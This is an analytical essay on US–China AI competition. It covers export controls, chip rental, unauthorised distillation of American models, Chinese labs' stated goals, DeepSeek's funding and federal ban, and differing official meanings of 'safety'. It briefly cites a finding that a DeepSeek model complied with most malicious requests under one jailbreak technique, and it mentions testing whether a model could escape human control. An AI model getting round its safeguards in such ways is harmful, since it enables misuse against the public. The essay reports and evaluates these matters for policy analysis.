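1. AI that can transform war, science and the economy will exist by 2028, and whoever controls it will be able to use it quickly.
2. The Chinese Communist Party would use a lead, or even parity, to tighten repression at home and gain power abroad.
3. Compute largely decides who leads, and China cannot make enough advanced chips.
4. Chinese labs stay close by smuggling or renting American chips and by distilling American models. If Washington stops this, the American lead could grow to 12–24 months.
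5. When rivals are neck and neck, companies skip safety tests and governments avoid regulating. A large lead gives them time.
6. Beijing is easier to engage on safety when it is well behind.

Anthropic concludes that Washington should tighten the chip controls, act against distillation and promote American AI abroad. Its claims about precautions and talks are supposed to extend the argument's appeal beyond people who favor American power to people who mainly fear the technology.

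### How far behind China is

Amodei estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had nearly matched American models 7–10 months older. In its 2028 paper, Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain. That summer, its head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, put the lead at six to nine months on a podcast, and his counterpart at OpenAI, Sasha Baker, put it at about six (the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*). 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that worries about AI risk, estimated six and a half months in late 2026, based on dozens of tests.

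These estimates use different methods, and four of the five come from companies that compete with Chinese labs, but they agree well enough to suggest that the gap between the models has hardly changed in almost two years. Amodei had expected export controls to greatly widen the gap in computing power with the next generation of data centres. Perhaps they did, but the gap between the models did not widen.

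Anthropic blames the loopholes. Chhabra thought the lead would be about 18 months without distillation. The researchers cited by 80,000 Hours put it at about 13 months based on computing power alone, which is only just inside Anthropic's range. Ending the rental of American chips would presumably lengthen the lead. A 12-month lead therefore looks plausible if enforcement works, but 24 months would require nearly everything to go right, including China not discovering how to make better use of scarce chips.

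### Chips made, bought and rented

Anthropic uses a forecast that Huawei will produce 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The forecast comes from an analysis of the two companies' product roadmaps. It is consistent with 80,000 Hours' estimate that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China.

But Chinese companies can also use chips made elsewhere. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States has only about 16 times China's total computing power, and that about two-thirds of China's will come from American chips by the end of 2027. Anthropic cites a study in which the American advantage would be about elevenfold if Washington tightened its controls. The 80,000 Hours figure is higher even without tighter controls, so the two estimates must count different things.

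Chinese companies buy some American chips legally, including more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026 that were just under the legal limits. Smugglers bring in others, and American prosecutors have accused a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Renting is the biggest channel. In 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data to the chips they had rented there could have taken months.

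In his DeepSeek essay, Amodei argued that smuggling could not supply millions of chips because $100 billion of trade would be hard to hide. He did not discuss renting chips, which could be done openly. Renting gives reason to doubt his early confidence in the controls, but it does not weaken the case for enforcing them. After Malaysia, under American pressure, began to require export permits for AI chips, China's server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent.

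Chhabra defends the controls by arguing that China might well be in the lead without them. It has talented researchers and is adding far more electricity than the United States, but the heads of its labs complain about a shortage of compute. Although nobody can check his claim directly, the complaints are decent evidence for it, because Chinese executives have no obvious reason to exaggerate how well an American policy works.

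### Nvidia's alternative

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, wanted to sell more chips to China. He argued that sales would keep Chinese developers using American technology, according to 80,000 Hours, a charity that disagrees with him. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, pushed to loosen limits on Nvidia's foreign sales while warning that the United States' lead was so small that "every month counts". The charity finds it suspicious that the people who talk most about the race want to sell to the other side.

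Nvidia has a clear financial interest, but the argument has some merit. Developers who build on Nvidia's chips depend on a company that the US government can regulate, while a ban gives China's own chipmakers a protected market.

Amodei compares this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. The comparison assumes that advanced chips are like weapons, which is what he needs to show. Huang answered that people use his chips for video games and medical imaging, and that he would not recommend atomic bombs to anybody. Anthropic has better replies than this comparison. Beijing was spending heavily on its own chip industry years before the controls, and Anthropic sees little sign that it will catch up. When Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip in January 2026, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it, to protect Chinese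 chipmakers. Beijing seems determined to stop depending on American chips whatever Washington sells.

The disagreement is largely about timing. Amodei says China is several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and that those are the years that matter. If he is right, it matters little that export controls encourage a Chinese chip industry that will mature later. But if AI takes decades to change the balance of power, the harm from a strong Chinese chip industry would outweigh the benefit of a few years' delay. Anthropic and Nvidia both want to spread American technology around the world, but they disagree about whether to sell it to China.

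### The dispute over distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model millions of questions, records the answers and, where possible, the reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. As Baker said on the podcast, OpenAI does this with its own models and allows customers to do some of it. The dispute is over companies that use false accounts and intermediaries to copy a competitor's model without permission.

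In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It later said Alibaba alone had exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. By September it had reported further attacks by seven Chinese labs, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. Its tone had changed considerably since January 2025, when Amodei took no position on whether DeepSeek had copied Western models and described its staff as "smart, curious researchers" rather than adversaries. In the 2028 paper Anthropic called distillation "systematic industrial espionage".

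China rejects the charge. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry calls distillation a common practice, accuses Washington of "double standards" and of seeking a monopoly, and threatens countermeasures. Some American critics also see a double standard. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that Anthropic is the right company to complain about copying, since it paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had pirated half a million books. The settlement makes Anthropic's complaint less sympathetic, but it doesn't change how much distillation helps Chinese labs.

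Distillation probably helps Chinese labs a lot. The Institute for Progress estimated that it closes about half the gap. But as Chhabra acknowledged, a lab that copies another stays behind it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent concluded from this that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us".

Amodei also argued in his January 2026 essay that if all companies in democracies stopped or slowed down, the authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". But if Chinese labs owe half their position to copying, they would also slow down when they had less to copy. They would still make progress, because they have capable researchers and ideas of their own. Still, the more they depend on distillation, the less the United States risks by slowing down.

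### Ding on unsupported certainty

Ding, who teaches at George Washington University and translates Chinese writing on AI, lists seven assumptions in the 2028 paper and compares Anthropic's confidence in them to religious dogma. He mainly disputes Anthropic's claim that a regime with a new military AI capability can field it "in weeks, not years". Ding has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armies, and did so mostly through communications, transport and logistics. The paper's source for "weeks" is a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where he thinks people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones.

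He also disputes that China would make better use of equally good models. Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, and he finds that the American military works more efficiently with private technology firms than China's does. He argues that keeping pace in AI would not by itself let China entrench repression around the world, just as the internet did not bring democracy to China, Russia or Iran. There are also not two separate national technologies to choose between, since the American start-up Perplexity offers its subscribers a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

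Ding's history is convincing about whole armies and economies, but less so about hacking, where a state can use a new tool almost as soon as it has one. With Anthropic's Mythos, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, reports suggested by early June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced the model, that the National Security Agency was using it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. A six-month lead could therefore matter a great deal in cyber operations, even if armies take twenty years to reorganise.

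Ding is also a little unfair about dates. He mocks Anthropic for moving the arrival of transformative AI from 2026 to 2028, but the company wrote that it expects such systems "to have arrived" by 2028, which is compatible with the earlier forecast. His reply to the possibility that AI will speed up its own development is weak because it relies on a small OpenAI experiment, in which three engineers built software without writing code by hand and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop". The experiment shows the difficulties of an early attempt but is little evidence of how long they will last.

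Anthropic itself warns that calling the competition a "race" can give the false impression of a finishing line, and prefers "an ongoing contest for advantage". But in the same paper it describes AI leadership as "in large part a race for compute", hopes to "lock in" a lead and ends by supporting those who want democracies to be "winning in 2028". The inconsistency affects the argument as well as the wording, because Anthropic's description of 2026 as a "breakaway opportunity" holds only if self-improving AI makes an early lead permanent.

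### Whether a lead makes developers careful

Anthropic argues that if Chinese labs are close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate. It notes that, as of 2025, only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It also cites a finding by CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, on jailbreaking, which means phrasing requests to get round a model's safeguards. Under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models.

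Both numbers measure less than they seem to. The first counts only what labs published, and a lab can run tests without publishing them. The second measures one DeepSeek model's resistance to one technique, and the White House had instructed CAISI to examine Chinese models, so independent evidence is useful. Anthropic cites an independent assessment, published in April 2026, in which Kimi K2.5 refused dangerous requests far less often than American models. Baker also finds Chinese models highly permissive, and thinks labs that distil a model copy its abilities without its safeguards. Leading Chinese models probably do have weaker safeguards.

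The figures show that Chinese labs take fewer precautions, but not that any lab takes fewer because a rival is close, which is the premise Anthropic's argument depends on. If anything, the 8 per cent is slight evidence against that premise, since American developers built those safeguards while China was less than a year behind. To support the premise, Anthropic would have to compare the same developer's precautions when its lead was wide and when it was narrow.

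The evidence about governments is better. Sacks's remark that every month counts is the kind of thing officials say when a lead is small, and supporters of the moratorium on state AI laws used the same reasoning in 2025. They would have needed a different argument if the lead had been two years.

A larger lead over China would make it easier for American labs to be cautious, but it would not require them to be, and they would still compete with one another. Anthropic probably worries less about a Chinese model six months behind than about an OpenAI model due next month. Amodei recognises this problem and wants a common legal framework to manage the race among companies in democracies, but he concedes that American policymakers have largely rejected his proposals.

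The 2028 paper does little to fill this gap. None of its three policy requests would require American companies to use the extra time for safety. In its good scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028, so nobody appears to be using much of that time. Elsewhere, Anthropic has asked for mandatory safeguards, and in September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to pace frontier development, but the paper mostly explains how to get the lead. Ding is "not convinced" that a large lead is safer at all, and cites a formal model with mixed results.

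### How Beijing hears it

Anthropic says it supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, and that these talks have the best prospects when the United States has a large advantage. A critic in *The Cairo Review* objects that Anthropic merges two claims, that advanced AI needs strong safety rules and that America should keep a decisive advantage over China. The more dangerous AI sounds, the stronger the case for keeping it from China, and the more reason Beijing has to treat American labs as part of a national security project. Safety standards then look like a way to shut China out. Both governments are likely to form closer ties with their labs and trust each other less.

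Anthropic and Amodei have tried to limit this effect. They say they respect the Chinese people and that China concerns them because it combines strong AI with an autocratic government. This may reassure Chinese researchers, but it can hardly reassure the Communist Party, which Anthropic names as the threat and Washington would have to negotiate with.

The Cairo Review also disputes part of Anthropic's account of the threat. It finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in their country's military industry, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency. Anthropic writes that the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Both claims can be true, because an army can use an open-weight model without much help from its developer.

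Ding adds that Washington has pushed China off American chips, which will make an AI agreement harder to verify if governments one day rely on monitoring built into chips. He allows that the export controls might be worth this drawback, but wants Anthropic to acknowledge it.

The events of 2026 partly support both sides. According to *The Cairo Review*, an AI dialogue was on the agenda of the May summit in Beijing primarily because of Mythos. An American advance had apparently made talks more attractive, as Anthropic would expect. But the American lead was well under a year at the time, so talks did not require a lead of 12–24 months.

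### What Washington did next

On 8 September 2026 the US government adopted much of Anthropic's language on distillation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, judged that Beijing probably knew about the campaigns, and called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies also challenged DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because it left out the true cost of data obtained by distillation. Amodei had accepted that figure at face value in January 2025.

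The agencies told American companies to look for suspicious accounts, give suspected copiers less useful answers, and share intelligence with one another, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Anthropic had asked for help with sharing intelligence, but it had also wanted Congress to make clear that such distillation is illegal, which an advisory cannot do.

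Anthropic probably influenced the advisory, though more through its evidence than through the 2028 paper. Each company can see only what happens on its own platform, so the agencies would have had trouble describing the campaigns without information from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The paper came too late to start the process, because by May the White House science office had already issued a memo on distillation and a House committee had unanimously approved a bill, both of which Anthropic cited.

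On 16 November the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, released a chip-rental rule that closely matches another of Anthropic's requests. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)). Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence, and the rule also covers data centres that train models for such companies (Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026)). Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand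 and Brazil also need a licence.

The government had been working to close this loophole for years before Anthropic's paper. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China, without saying whether that included renting. In May 2025 it warned that training models for Chinese companies in foreign data centres could be a sign of military use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. It had also supported a bill to extend its powers over remote access. BIS now claims that the 2023 rule banned such rentals all along. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) expects that claim to surprise many companies.

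The timing of the rule has other possible explanations. BIS said the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign of a split within the government. Huang had resigned from Nvidia days earlier, in a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy linked to one of its customers. New chip controls were presumably harder to oppose that week than in the spring.

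People with these views had also moved between government and the company. Before joining Anthropic, Chhabra coordinated the Biden administration's strategy for technology competition with China. When Anthropic asks for tighter chip controls, it is partly asking officials to continue a policy its staff helped make. Its public arguments did not always succeed. The Trump administration approved the sale of H200 chips to China in January 2026, the same month Amodei wrote that America should "absolutely not be selling chips" to the Communist Party.

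## How developers in China and Europe describe themselves

The founders of Chinese AI labs talk publicly about AGI and open models, and much less about beating America. The Chinese government does talk about national strength, but it says very little about AGI. In arguing for a large lead over China, Anthropic assumes that whatever a Chinese lab achieves will strengthen the Chinese Communist Party. That may be right, even though the labs don't present themselves that way.

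### Liang Wenfeng's account of DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng started DeepSeek with money from High-Flyer, his quantitative hedge fund. He gave two long interviews to the Chinese outlet Waves. In the first, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), he said he had set up a separate company to build large models because they had no direct connection with finance. By the second, in July 2024, DeepSeek's V2 model had started a price war among Chinese AI firms. "We never intended to be a disruptor," he said, in MR Online's translation. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of the same interview, describes a company that preferred basic research to commercial products, had no plans to raise money and had promised to release all its models openly.

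Liang did express a national purpose. He discussed with his interviewer, Yu, why Chinese firms settle for copying and commercialisation, and he hoped DeepSeek would encourage more "hardcore innovation" across the Chinese economy. That goal does not require any other country to lose. His complaint about Washington was practical. UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* quotes him as saying that DeepSeek's problem "has never been funding, but the export control on advanced chips".

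Liang was talking to the business press, whereas Altman and Amodei often address officials, and he may say different things to officials. In January 2025 the Chinese government invited him to a symposium to comment on its policies, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. His interviews cannot show what he asks for in such meetings.

DeepSeek finally took outside money in 2026. In *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, Jiang (2026) reports that Liang repeatedly told investors he was committed to AGI. A transcript of a four-hour investor meeting then leaked. State-owned Yicai, cited in The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, reported from a transcript that Liang put AGI ahead of maximising profit and would probably keep his best models open. The Low Down, which published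 selections from the leaked document, says he also discussed the compute gap with the United States.

Bloomberg has not verified the transcript of Liang's supposed remarks about competition with America. After the remarks spread online, he delayed signing agreements with new backers, partly out of frustration at the reports, according to Fortune (2026). Altman, by contrast, had published his views on that competition in *The Washington Post*. Liang is a private man, and a Chinese founder has political reasons to avoid commenting on relations with Washington, so his reticence is weak evidence of what he thinks.

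### Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba

DeepSeek's Chinese competitors have similar aims. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said on an earnings call in February 2025 that AGI was the company's main goal. Within days, Alibaba announced it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. The heads of Zhipu and Moonshot have also said they are working towards AGI.

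All three companies publish the weights of many of their models, though Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, notes that Alibaba has kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship closed. They publish weights partly to win users abroad, where customers may hesitate to rely on a Chinese supplier. That gives them little reason to call themselves instruments of Chinese power, whereas American labs that want Pentagon contracts have good reason to stress their patriotism.

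Tang Jie, co-founder of Zhipu (also called Z.AI), has come closest to the language of OpenAI's Charter. Speaking about AI systems that improve themselves, he said that countries would have to cooperate to guarantee safety "for not just one country, but for all the world". American agencies had recently accused his company of copying American models on an industrial scale. OpenAI's history of mixing universal and national language suggests that a company can call for global cooperation while also competing along national lines.

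### What the Chinese state says it wants

China's main plan for AI is the AI+ Initiative, which the State Council issued in August 2025. According to Transformer, the plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its headline targets are for adoption. The government wants new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The plan's most urgent purposes are to support the economy and cope with an ageing population.

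The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, includes a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The wording is cautious, and it may be a smaller commitment than it seems in English, because the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". China's economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Chinese Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its "economic, political and social goals, five years from now".

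The AI+ document also calls AI an international public good that should benefit humanity. Like OpenAI's promise to serve everyone, this claim helps the party making it. It makes American chip controls look like hoarding and Chinese models that anyone can download look generous. Beijing may also believe it, since a country behind in chips gains more from sharing than the leader does.

Chinese state media are less restrained. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how American officials, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek after it released R1. Xinhua celebrated an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China in the lead, and it accused Washington of trying to strangle Chinese industry. Zero-sum language about AI is therefore not unique to the United States. On Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, engineers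 who cheered for DeepSeek also pointed out that it still depended on Nvidia's software.

American officials took the same Nvidia chips as evidence that export controls leaked and needed tightening, while Xinhua took them as evidence that the controls had failed. Liu and Widder describe a cycle in which people use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite those measures as proof of the race. Their comparison shows that each side could fit the same facts into its own story, but it doesn't measure how much policy resulted from those stories.

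### Is China racing to AGI?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Cave warned about race rhetoric in 2018. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh objects to its current version, the story that the United States and China are racing to an AGI that will give the winner a decisive strategic advantage. According to a Transformer article by one of his co-authors, he calls this a "dangerous fiction" because the story leads American policymakers to act on a false picture of China, and because their actions could make that picture true.

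The state plans are one piece of evidence for this view. Another is that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise the country's compute, which a serious state-led AGI project would need, according to Transformer. Chinese labs also have much less money than American ones. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including its stock market listing, less than a sixth of what Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI. Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute for general AI, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world, which is a different approach from training ever larger language models.

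In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan argues that Chinese developers are competing hard over "efficiency, adoption, and physical integration" (putting AI into robots, cars and factories) rather than AGI. He attributes this to constraints on the industry as well as Beijing's priorities. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that Chinese labs have too few advanced chips and too little capital to bet everything on scale. If scarcity explains their restraint, they might race for AGI as soon as they had the chips. Amodei could reasonably cite this as evidence that export controls work.

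There is also direct evidence that China has some interest in the contest. Its leading labs openly pursue AGI, and Alibaba's budget of 380 billion yuan is large, though it also covers cloud computing. The state also owns part of DeepSeek. According to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*, a government-backed AI fund invested about $150 million in the company, which had already aligned itself with Beijing's goal of technological self-sufficiency by helping Huawei and other chipmakers run large models.

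The fund got unusual terms. It invested directly, kept its voting rights and may sell when it likes, while other investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang controls, lock it up for five years and give up any vote. The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round* notes that Reuters could not verify these details. CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* concludes that companies dealing with DeepSeek are effectively dealing with Liang and Beijing.

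The sums suggest a smaller role. At a valuation above $50 billion, $150 million buys about 0.3 per cent of the company. Liang controlled roughly 84 per cent before the round and put in about $3 billion himself. The fund had planned to lead the round but ended up with a small part of it, which does not look like a state takeover. Beijing hardly needs shares to influence DeepSeek, though, since it can use regulation, access to chips and ordinary political pressure. The special terms matter mainly as a sign that Liang could refuse a vote to Tencent but not to the state.

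The evidence of DeepSeek's ties to the Chinese military is mixed. Reuters reported in October 2025 that it had seen about a dozen tenders from Chinese army bodies that mentioned DeepSeek's models. An American official had earlier told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping Chinese military and intelligence operations, and FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened* repeated the allegation. The tenders are stronger evidence than the allegation, but they show the army's interest in DeepSeek's models more than the company's cooperation.

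In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies, from which it may no longer buy. The same update added the carmakers BYD and NIO and two solar manufacturers (Holland & Knight, 2026). According to the National Law Review, a company can qualify by being in a "military-civil fusion" zone, so the listing alone does not show that Alibaba builds AI for the army. Alibaba and the Pentagon were soon in court, and a Pentagon memo on purchasing rules cites a July order from the case (Department of War, 2026).

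Several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, the state gives them some help, and the army wants to use what they produce. This is much less than a national programme to reach AGI first, though outsiders might not know about a secret one. Ó hÉigeartaigh's phrase fairly describes the claim that Beijing is already in an all-out race. It would be misleading if it suggested that American developers have no real Chinese competitors, because a strong model from DeepSeek puts pressure on OpenAI even if no official in Beijing asked for it.

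### The order against DeepSeek

On 24 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology. It does not apply to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies or private users. The department made the order public only on 19 October, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that agencies had 60 days from July to request an exception. That deadline passed before the order became public.

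The Department of Homeland Security based its order against DeepSeek on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, the law under which the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in September. The Pentagon distrusted Anthropic because of the limits the company set on its own product, whereas Homeland Security distrusted DeepSeek mainly because of where it operates. DeepSeek keeps data on servers in China, where the law gives the government broad access to private companies' systems. The department describes DeepSeek as "privately owned" in the order, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). It needed to show only that the Chinese state could compel DeepSeek to act on its behalf, not that the company was an arm of the state.

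That is a sensible reason to keep officials from typing government business into DeepSeek's app, even though Outlook India's *US Orders Removal Of DeepSeek From Federal Agency Systems* is right that the stated risks do not show that DeepSeek ever passed on government data. The argument is weaker for a copy of the model running on an American company's servers, because prompts need not reach China. For those copies, the department argued that the models might contain malware or other flaws, but the research it cited found vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. The US government's 2025 tests, which found DeepSeek's models less secure than American ones, would have been better evidence for this part of the order.

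CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* points out that some of the stated risks, such as the collection of personal data, could also apply to American models. The order names no other Chinese developer, although American agencies have accused Moonshot and Alibaba of distillation too. Microsoft offers DeepSeek's R1 to its customers, and Amazon's cloud service began offering Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in October, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026), which got the Amazon news from Zhipu.

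The order probably had little immediate effect. The Pentagon's network agency had started blocking DeepSeek in January 2025, and NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems* lists the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department among the others that barred it. The Department of Agriculture also blocked it that January, and by mid-2025 had recorded only one attempt to use it since. China's foreign ministry responded to the order by accusing Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian networks over security risks*.

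The order implies that nothing Liang could say about research or openness would answer the department's main objection, because he cannot change Chinese law. Once a foreign government sees a developer as subject to a hostile state, the developer no longer benefits from presenting itself as independent. It then has less to lose by moving closer to its own government, the likely source of its remaining customers and chips.

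### Mistral and independence from both powers

A European government that applied Homeland Security's test consistently would worry about American suppliers too. American authorities can demand data that American companies hold on servers abroad, and in February 2026 Hegseth threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms.

Mistral, a Paris company that publishes the weights of many of its models, presents itself as a way for Europe to gain sovereignty over AI. By sovereignty it means that European governments and firms can run AI on infrastructure they control, without depending on the United States or China. OpenAI also offers countries sovereignty over their data, but this amounts to some control within an American system, while Mistral promises a way out of that system. Mistral's pitch does not depend on Europe defeating a rival.

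Mistral still relies partly on American technology. The Dutch firm ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, became its largest shareholder in 2025, but Mistral planned its own data centre around chips from Nvidia, an American company. Its talk of sovereignty also helps it commercially, because it cannot outspend OpenAI and benefits if customers care where a model comes from. Seeking this kind of sovereignty is less hostile than racing for dominance, though it can still turn into protectionism.

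### What "safety" means in three sets of documents

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) examines why governments that all talk about safety and risk regulate AI so differently. It studies how official texts from the EU, the United States and China describe AI. The texts date from 2023 to 2025 and include the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

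They moved a window of 15 words through the texts and recorded which terms appeared in it together. To measure how closely two terms x and y are linked, they used normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(x, y) = log[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] / −log p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. A score of 0 means the two terms appear together as often as they would by chance, and 1 means they always appear together. Guo and Zhang dropped weak links, built a network from the rest and calculated how well connected each term was.

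| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-connected term | "high risk" (0.367) | "risk" (0.388) | *anquan*, "safety" or "security" (0.286) |
| Terms closest to "safety", with NPMI | health (0.517), security (0.319) | robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) | stability (0.242), evaluation (0.226) |
| AI as the authors interpret it | A product to certify | A system to optimise | Infrastructure to keep stable |

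Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under the same name. In Europe, safety means that a product does not harm people's health or rights. In China, one word covers both technical safety and national security, and the texts tie it to social order and control over content. If so, Washington and Beijing could reach an agreement on "AI safety" while meaning different things by the term.

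The European result looks solid, because "health" appears in 975 windows. The claim that Americans understand safety as robustness looks poorly supported, because it seems to depend on one mention each of "robustness" and "reliability". A single use of a word falls into 15 overlapping windows, and each of these words appears in exactly 15 windows in the study's tables. The Chinese result has somewhat more support, with at least nine mentions of "stability".

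Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts may differ from enforcement and that their dataset covers only a few years. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so the American texts partly describe a policy that no longer exists. The study also leaves out companies, and official texts on regulation would be unlikely to reveal a secret AGI programme. The study's strongest claim, that these differences make coordination structurally prohibitive, goes beyond what word counts can show. Governments with different ideas of safety can still agree on a specific test or prohibition.

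### Chinese safety advocates and Chinese practice

The main evidence that American race language hurts Chinese safety advocates is still an anecdote, a remark about the AI Action Plan that Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai. Ng, who works on international AI governance in Beijing, makes a related complaint that the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". This is an opinion, though a better-informed one than most.

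Evidence of the effect is clearer inside the United States. When Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, according to Transformer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Chinese researchers who want to work with Americans can see that doing so might damage the Americans' reputations.

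Chinese labs' record on safety had been poor. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, which found that only 3.6 per cent, or about 31, came with a published safety report. But practice changed in late 2026. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model with independent evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its latest Kimi model, and Zhipu carried out security reviews before releasing GLM 5.3's weights in stages.

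The government moved in the same direction when it added the risk of losing control over AI to the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September. Officials also announced plans for a law covering the technology's whole life cycle. Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, thinks a party so concerned with control has little incentive to let autonomous machines operate unchecked, even while its officials publicly dismiss existential risk as American fearmongering.

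All this happened while American leaders were talking about dominance, which is evidence against the idea that such talk simply stops people in China from urging caution. The talk may still have done harm, since Chinese advocates of caution might have won more, or won earlier, without it. Several of the measures are also steps that companies chose to take once, and outsiders will learn more from whether they take them again when a competitor is about to release a better model.

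## Safety commitments that depend on what competitors do

Chinese labs became more cautious in late 2026 even though American leaders were talking about dominance. Years earlier, American labs had adopted written policies that set out when they will hold back a model. If fear of losing to China makes a developer less careful, signs of it may appear in the conditions under which these policies let a company take fewer precautions.

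### How a frontier safety policy works

A frontier safety policy is a developer's plan for models that could cause a catastrophe. The developer names a capability threshold, meaning a dangerous ability that a future model might have, and lists the safeguards such a model would need. It also decides in advance what to do if the safeguards are not ready.

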